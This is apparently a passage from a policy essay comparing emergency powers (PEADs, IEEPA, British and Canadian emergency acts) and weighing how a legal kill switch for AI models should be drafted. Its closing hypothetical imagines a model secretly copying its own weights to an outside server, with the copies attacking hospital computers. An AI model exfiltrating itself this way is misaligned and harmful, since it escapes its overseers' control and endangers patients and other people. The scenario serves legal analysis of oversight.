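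Equipment for remote shutdowns could also attract attackers. In the same debate, another MP worried about hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that turned out to have kill switches. Even if Parliament had approved a switch in a British data centre, a hostile state that gained access to it could do similar damage. Regular exercises would help operators find weaknesses, and a system in which staff on site had to confirm an order would be safer than one that a minister could operate remotely.

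False alarms are likely because officials would have to decide quickly whether an AI system had caused an attack. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, told TechRound that by the time a system needs switching off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed". He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the Hugging Face attack supports his claim, since OpenAI's staff saw an alert weeks before they stopped the evaluation. Better monitoring would also reduce the risk of shutting down the wrong system by giving ministers more evidence.

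A mistaken order does much less harm if it stops only training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume with little lost work. Each idle day of the 29,000-chip run would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip per hour, which a large AI company could afford. A mistaken order to switch off a deployed model could interrupt a hospital or a bank within minutes. Legislators could reasonably let officials pause training for a few days on weaker evidence, and require much stronger evidence before officials cut off users or take possession of a data centre.

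## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Who drafted it | Trigger | Speed | Checks | How it ends | Text public? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEADs | Agencies, with OLC's review | Secret | On signature | Courts, after use | Unknown, though a president can revoke an order | No | No known use |
| American standby statutes, such as IEEPA | Congress | Usually the president's declaration | At once | Courts; Congress, in practice by a two-thirds vote | After a year, unless the president continues the emergency | Yes | Often |
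| British wartime regulations, 1939 | Officials, in secret | Ministers thought a rule "necessary or expedient" | Days after the Act passed | Either House could annul | With the Act, after a year unless both Houses extended it | Only once in force | Yes |
| Defense Resources Act | Federal officials | Enactment by Congress | As fast as Congress voted | Congress's vote | Unclear | A House subcommittee saw it | Never enacted |
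| Gasoline rationing plan, 1980 | Energy Department, after public comment | Normally a 20 percent shortfall | Several months | Congress could reject it beforehand | When the authority to ration expired | Yes | No |
| British draft detention bills, 2011 | Home Office | Ministers found the 14-day limit too short | As fast as Parliament voted | Parliament's vote | Temporary by design | Yes | No |
| Civil Contingencies Act | British government and Parliament | A defined emergency and an urgent need for new rules | At once | Both Houses, within seven days; courts | After 30 days | Yes | No |
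| Emergencies Act | Canadian government and Parliament | A defined emergency that no other law can deal with | At once | Both Houses; courts; an inquiry | After 30 to 120 days, depending on the type | Yes | Once |
| Export letter, June 2026 | Commerce Department | The department's own finding of a risk | At once | Licence application; courts | When the department withdrew it | No, a private letter | Yes, for 18 days |
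| AI Kill Switch Act | Members of Congress | A listed incident "has occurred" | On the secretary's order | Petition to the secretary; appeals court | When the secretary withdraws it or a court sets it aside | Yes | Not enacted |
| British AI shutdown clause | An MP and a campaign group | A compromise that AI helped cause, with catastrophic risk | On the minister's order | Report to Parliament; limited appeal | No expiry date | Yes | Not enacted |

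### Secrecy and speed

A president can sign a published order as quickly as a secret one. British ministers can make regulations at once under the Civil Contingencies Act, which anyone can read, and Canada's power to freeze accounts took effect within a day of the declaration. A PEAD is fast because officials have already done the drafting and legal review. The gasoline rationing plan, the slowest instrument in the table, was public, but it took months because officials had to write detailed rules, and they would have needed that time for a secret plan too.

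Secrecy helped British officials keep their detention rule in the 1930s, while Congress openly rejected the first American rationing plan. Publishing a draft can therefore lead to its rejection. How bad that is depends on whether the government should have had the power.

Secrecy can also make a draft less ready for use, as happened with the FBI's outdated set of PEADs. A government can publish the legal power and still classify the details that need protection, such as code words or the location of backup sites.

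### Who has to act for a power to end

American national emergencies and British emergency regulations both have expiry dates, but only the British regulations need Parliament's approval to continue, which helps explain why American emergencies often last for years. Canada's government gave up its emergency powers after nine days, before the Senate had voted. The pending vote may have hurried ministers, though police had already cleared the protests.

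Requiring a vote doesn't guarantee a short emergency. The British Act of 1939 needed regular extensions but remained law for almost twenty years. The June export letter had no expiry date but lasted only 18 days, because the company and the government both wanted the models back. How long an emergency lasts also depends on the kind of crisis. Most American emergencies support sanctions, and disputes with foreign governments tend to last.

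The clearest evidence comes from powers that stayed in force unless someone voted to end them. In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end the border emergency, but it continued because Trump vetoed the resolution.

### Narrow triggers

Governments have often avoided narrow triggers by using another law, as Britain did in 2020. David Cole, a lawyer who represented people detained after the attacks of September 2001, gives an American example in his law review essay *The Priority of Morality* (2004). In 2001 Congress gave the attorney general a new power to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism, but required him to charge or release them within seven days and allowed them to challenge their detention in court. More than two years later, he had never used it. He had instead detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under older immigration and criminal laws, many of them without charge for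 much longer than seven days.

In *This Time is Different?*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that many governments treated executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency during the pandemic.

Other governments changed the trigger or misjudged it. British ministers widened their detention rule in May 1940, six months after narrowing it to satisfy MPs. Canada's cabinet used a power with a narrow trigger, and two courts later said the conditions had not been met. These examples probably exaggerate how often narrow triggers fail, because there is little to study when a minister decides that a situation doesn't qualify and does nothing.

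### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) tried to design an emergency power that would be hard to prolong. He feared that repressive laws would accumulate with each terrorist attack.

His argument begins with the purpose of emergency powers. An attack like that of September 2001 terrifies people, but in his view it does not threaten the survival of an established democracy. The government needs extra powers to reassure the public and prevent a second attack, and this need should pass. Judges are unreliable protectors in the meantime. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Ackerman therefore relied mainly on legislators, and wanted each renewal to be harder to get:

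- The executive acts alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature is not sitting.
- A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
- The next two months need 60 percent of the vote, and the two after that need 70 percent.
- Every later renewal needs 80 percent.

At the last stage of Ackerman's proposal, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency, whereas under the National Emergencies Act, 34 senators can keep one going. Ackerman expected that a president who would soon need the opposition's votes would use the powers more gently. Such a president would also have more reason to hide mistakes, so Ackerman wanted opposition members to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency and to have immediate access to all documents.

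South Africa has a simple version of this system. After the first few months, its constitution requires 60 percent of the National Assembly to approve each extension of up to three months. Ackerman noted that the governing party then held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. Poland is stricter, limiting an emergency to 90 days with a single 60-day extension. Ackerman rejected that approach because the powers end even if the danger continues.

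Cole replied that Ackerman's plan has the same fault. After six or seven months, 21 percent of legislators could end an emergency that the other 79 percent thought was still real. People can react to danger with denial as well as panic, and the minority might be in denial. Cole also doubted that terrorist emergencies are short, since al-Qaeda was still a deadly threat more than two years after the attacks. A supporter could answer that a threat lasting for years calls for ordinary legislation, which needs only a majority, but that answer is weaker if the legislature has not had time to write a suitable law.

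Cole's practical objection is harder to answer. Ackerman would have limited each person's detention to 45 to 60 days, so many detainees would have been released before any vote needed more than a simple majority. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) added in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that Ackerman had left unclear which powers a declaration would give the executive and who would decide. The escalator controls how long a power lasts, so legislators would still have to define the power.

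### Gross and breaking the law openly

Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, took a more radical approach. He worried that when judges stretch the law to permit an extreme measure, their ruling remains after the crisis for later governments to use. Justice Jackson had made a similar point in his *Korematsu* dissent, comparing the principle behind the decision to "a loaded weapon".

Gross would leave the law unchanged. If officials believe they must break it to prevent a disaster, they should do so openly and ask the public to approve afterwards. If the public refuses, the officials may face legal liability. Gross expects uncertainty about whether the public will approve to deter officials from breaking the law unless they think it truly necessary.

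Ackerman's main objection is that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may keep breaking the law. They would be asking a frightened public for approval, which would give them a reason to keep it frightened. Congress authorised the suspension of habeas corpus two years after Lincoln began it, but the Civil War was still going on, so Congress could hardly judge his actions calmly.

PEADs also fit badly with Gross's theory. An official who carries out a signed order can point to OLC's approval of the draft, which removes much of the uncertainty that is supposed to make officials careful. The theory also depends on the public approving or condemning the measure, which people cannot do if they never hear about it.

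### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argued the opposite, that judges should give the executive more freedom in a crisis because fast, decisive action is worth more when the danger is greater. Deference will allow some violations of rights, but they think violations that would be intolerable in normal times can become tolerable when the stakes are higher. In its strong form, deference means that a court accepts any emergency measure with a rational basis.

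Posner and Vermeule say their critics have to show that emergencies make executive action systematically worse. Showing that governments make mistakes in emergencies is not enough, because governments also make mistakes in ordinary times. Posner and Vermeule examine two arguments that emergencies do have this effect.

One argument is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never fully shrinking back. Critics reply that nobody has explained what would let powers rise but stop them from falling. They add that changes in technology and population could have caused the long growth of executive power, and that individual rights have also grown.

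The other argument is that frightened people support bad policies, so the law should restrain them. Posner and Vermeule find this theory no better developed than the ratchet theory. If they are right about both, judges have no general reason to be stricter in emergencies.

The cases give some support to each side of the debate about the ratchet. Britain released nearly all its wartime detainees before the war in Europe ended, and Congress made old emergency powers dormant in 1978. But the number of American emergencies has kept rising since then, because a president can renew one far more easily than Congress can end it.

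Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, challenged the idea that urgency calls for discretion. When his daughter was in a coma and needed a transfusion, two nurses checked her blood type, one reading aloud from the bag and the other from her chart, then swapped and repeated the check. They followed this rehearsed routine even though every second mattered, because people under pressure can make fatal mistakes.

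A defender of discretion would say that nurses see the same problems repeatedly, while a president may face something new. Holmes answers that people responding to a new emergency still panic, fixate on one threat and miss another, or refuse to admit a mistake.

This is a good argument for drafting procedures in advance, but it only partly answers Posner and Vermeule, who wrote about how judges should review decisions. A government could follow a strict checklist before acting and still ask courts to defer to it afterwards. Courts would have more reason to defer if the checklist required a second agency to confirm the evidence, for example. In June, nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the export letter.

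### What the cross-country studies found

Bjørnskov and Voigt have tested how emergency rules work across many countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes their Index of Emergency Powers, which scores a constitution on six features. Three measure how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, who must consent, and what grounds are allowed. The other three measure what the government gains, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and take property or censor the media. Each feature gets a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for rules that favour the government.

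Their most striking result concerns deaths in natural disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report that more people die where the constitution gives the executive more emergency powers. The analysis behind this used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. It included only disasters that affected at least one in every thousand people. In simplified form, the model was:

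ln(killed) = a + b × ln(affected) + c × index + controls

The controls included income, population, region, form of government and the previous year's deaths. A positive value of c means that, among disasters affecting the same number of people, more people died where the index was higher. The researchers found this pattern for the powers a government gains, and the ability to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no consistent difference to deaths.

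The researchers think governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims. That may be right, but the result did not depend on whether a government had declared an emergency. This is puzzling if the powers caused the deaths, since a government normally gets those powers only after a declaration. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also be worse at enforcing building codes or organising rescues, in ways the controls missed. The researchers found no sign that disaster-prone countries had written broader powers.

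How easy it is to declare an emergency seems to affect how often governments do so. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) counted at least 137 countries with one or more emergencies between 1985 and 2014. Governments declared more of them where the rules made it easier, though Bjørnskov and Voigt stress that natural disasters and political turmoil need separate analysis.

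*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke the constitution's rules during it or kept it going too long. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

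In a smaller group of 97 emergencies over domestic events, breaches were also more likely where the constitution allowed more grounds for declaring an emergency. This is some evidence against broad triggers, since a longer list of permitted grounds might be expected to make the law easier to obey. But the data exclude cases where a government avoids a narrow trigger by issuing decrees instead of declaring an emergency.

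The pandemic partly reversed the pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law raised the risk. Democracies may have broken their rules more often, or their breaches may have been easier to discover. In Canada, for example, the challengers to the 2022 emergency relied on evidence from a public inquiry that few autocracies would have held.

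These studies are a limited guide to the cases in the table. The index scores constitutions, but most of the American, British and Canadian powers are in ordinary statutes. The index also would not cover PEADs. Probably few of the emergencies in the data involved a shutdown aimed at one company.

### Two clauses for one AI shutdown power

Suppose a legislature wants to let a minister order a company to switch off an AI model after a serious incident. It has two drafts that differ only in how an order ends. Under the expiring clause, an order ends after 14 days unless the legislature approves it, while under the open-ended clause it lasts until the minister revokes it. The company can challenge the order in court under either clause.

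A monitoring tool reports that a widely used model has secretly copied its own weights to an outside server. The minister orders a shutdown that evening. Three days later, engineers discover that a contractor had made the copy as a routine backup.

The minister could revoke the order immediately under either clause, but would have to admit that thousands of businesses had lost a service for nothing. Under the open-ended clause, the minister can ask for more tests, and the company has to persuade either the minister or a judge. Under the expiring clause, the minister has to defend the order before legislators or let it lapse on day 14. The drawback of the deadline is that a minister who would have revoked the order on day 5 might quietly wait for it to expire.

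The June export letter suggests that the benefit of a time limit may be modest. A 14-day limit would have ended that order on 26 June, four days before the department did, and a 30-day limit would have made no difference.

This time the incident is real. The model has copied itself, and the copies are attacking hospital computers. The company switches off the original and helps find the copies, but it needs 45 days to make the model safe to use again.

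The open-ended clause keeps the model off for as long as necessary. But nothing forces the minister to lift the order after day 45, so the minister could keep it in place to win unrelated concessions from the company. Under the expiring clause, the legislature has to vote by day 14, perhaps on evidence that members can see only in private. If they approve the order, they can set a new end date and require the company to report on its repairs. If they are deadlocked or away for an election, the company may legally switch a dangerous model back on. The power is meant for companies that would do so, though a responsible one would probably wait.

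Ackerman's rising majorities would be risky here. He expected the need for emergency detention to fade within months, but a dangerous model that nobody repairs is just as dangerous a year later. Repeated simple-majority votes would suit this case better. The expiring clause would also need a rule to stop the minister from reissuing the same order on day 15 without new evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all orders are false alarms, that a needless shutdown costs users $10 million a day, and that it would last until day 40 under the open-ended clause. The expiring clause would end it 26 days sooner, saving $260 million per false alarm. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance the legislature fails to approve a justified order in time. The expiring clause is then cheaper on average only if switching the dangerous model back on would do less than $5.2 billion of harm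 ($260 million divided by 0.05).

Some of the AI disasters that legislators fear would cost far more than that. But if the chance of a failed vote fell to 0.5 percent, the threshold would rise to $52 billion. The drafters could reduce that chance by guaranteeing a vote by day 10, recalling absent members, and letting an order continue for a short fixed period if an attack or an election made a vote impossible. These provisions would probably matter more than whether the limit was 14 days or 30.
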